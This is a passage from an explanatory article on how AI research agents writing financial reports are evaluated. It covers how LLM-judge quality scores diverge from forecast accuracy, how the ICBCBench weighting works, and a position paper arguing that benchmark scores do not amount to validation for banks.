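Agreement with experts about the quality of a report doesn't show that the report is right. Haque and colleagues could test this because the reports contained forecasts. They compared the forecasts of revenue, earnings and other figures with the actual results, and had another model check whether the cited sources supported each claim:

| Author of the report | Quality according to GPT-5 (1 to 4) | Average forecast error | Claims that the cited source supported |
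|---|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 2.84 | 17.1% | – |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1% | 69.6% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 86.0% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 53.2% |

The professional analysts had the best reports and the smallest forecast error, but among the agents, report quality did not predict forecast accuracy. Grok tied for the lowest quality score and had the smallest share of supported claims, yet its forecasts were the most accurate of any agent's and nearly matched the analysts'. Perplexity's reports had the second-best quality score and the largest forecast error.

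Four agents are too few to establish a general relationship. The forecasts may also look better than they should, because the agents wrote their reports after the forecast period had begun or even after the company had published its results. The researchers told the agents to use only earlier information and found that almost all the sources they cited met this requirement, but later information that the agents didn't cite could still have influenced the forecasts.

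GPT-5 may still have judged the reports correctly by the rubric, which covered whether they explained their assumptions and explored alternatives. An investor also needs to know whether the forecasts will come true, which the quality score doesn't measure.

*ICBCBench* shows a similar gap. Besides writing reports, the AI systems answered 40 English questions with known answers, such as which stock exchange operator had announced an acquisition. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.5 running in the DeerFlow agent framework got almost the same rubric scores for their English reports (81.0 and 81.1). But Kimi answered only 17.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-5.5.

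The ranking also depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. The final report score is 80% the judge's rubric score, 10% whether sources support the claims and 10% the quality of the sources. Most systems have no published figures for the last two, and their final scores are exactly 80% of their rubric scores, as if they had earned no points for sources. OpenAI's o3 deep research agent came first on the English reports with 71.8 points, but would have come seventh on its rubric score alone.

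### Questions the judge could not answer alone

For the questions with known answers, the judge compares each response with a reference answer, so it doesn't need to know the answer itself. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and even the newer GPT-5.5 got only 27.5% of the English questions right without an agent framework. A judge of similar ability relying on its own knowledge could not reliably tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

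The quality of the grading then depends on the people who wrote the reference answers. Economics and finance students helped write the questions from more than 20,000 financial reports, and at least three other students independently solved each question. This check matters because a wrong reference answer can make a judge reject correct work, as the physics experiments showed. Correct answers to financial questions can also become outdated.

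A reference answer helps much less with a full report, because two analysts can make different recommendations about the same company and both argue well. As with medical answers, experts can still list what a good report must include, such as mention of a pending acquisition, and the judge can check the report against that list.

### From judge scores to validation

Even an accurate judge of explanations can't establish that a financial system is safe to use. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a judge's score can help locate a problem but doesn't prove that a system is ready. They work at Prometeia, which has experience validating AI applications at financial institutions.

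Their main reason is that a bank deploys a system, not just a model. The system may search internal documents, call other software, update records and pass difficult cases to staff. The final answer can look correct even if the system consulted the wrong document, ignored an access restriction or failed to alert a person, so a judge that reads only the answer can't detect these failures. A high score also wouldn't show that a lender's explanations meet its legal duty to give the actual reasons for denying credit.

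Payzun and colleagues therefore want banks to examine the data, the model's design and performance, the rules for its use, and the technical infrastructure. For systems that take actions, they recommend inspecting the record of each step and rerunning tasks with one part changed. For example, if the system still gives a wrong answer when it receives the right document, the search was not the only problem. They would repeat the relevant tests whenever the bank changes the model, the prompt or the documents.

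They still see a role for LLM judges when used with detailed rubrics, fixed model versions and regular comparison with human ratings. They also warn against relying on averages, which can hide rare but serious failures. In the merchant study, for example, some models placed categories with low measured risk in the very high risk group, a mistake that could lead a payment company to turn away good customers. A model can make this mistake and still have a respectable overall correlation.

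This position paper reports no experiment, so it can't show how many failures its approach would catch or whether the extra work would be worthwhile for a low-risk tool. But some of its recommendations are easy to try on the published data. One is to send cases to an expert when judges disagree strongly, instead of averaging their scores. That rule would have flagged the completeness scores for Gemini's rationales, which ranged from 7.4 to 10. It would not have revealed the judges' shared leniency, which became visible only when the payment experts scored the same texts.
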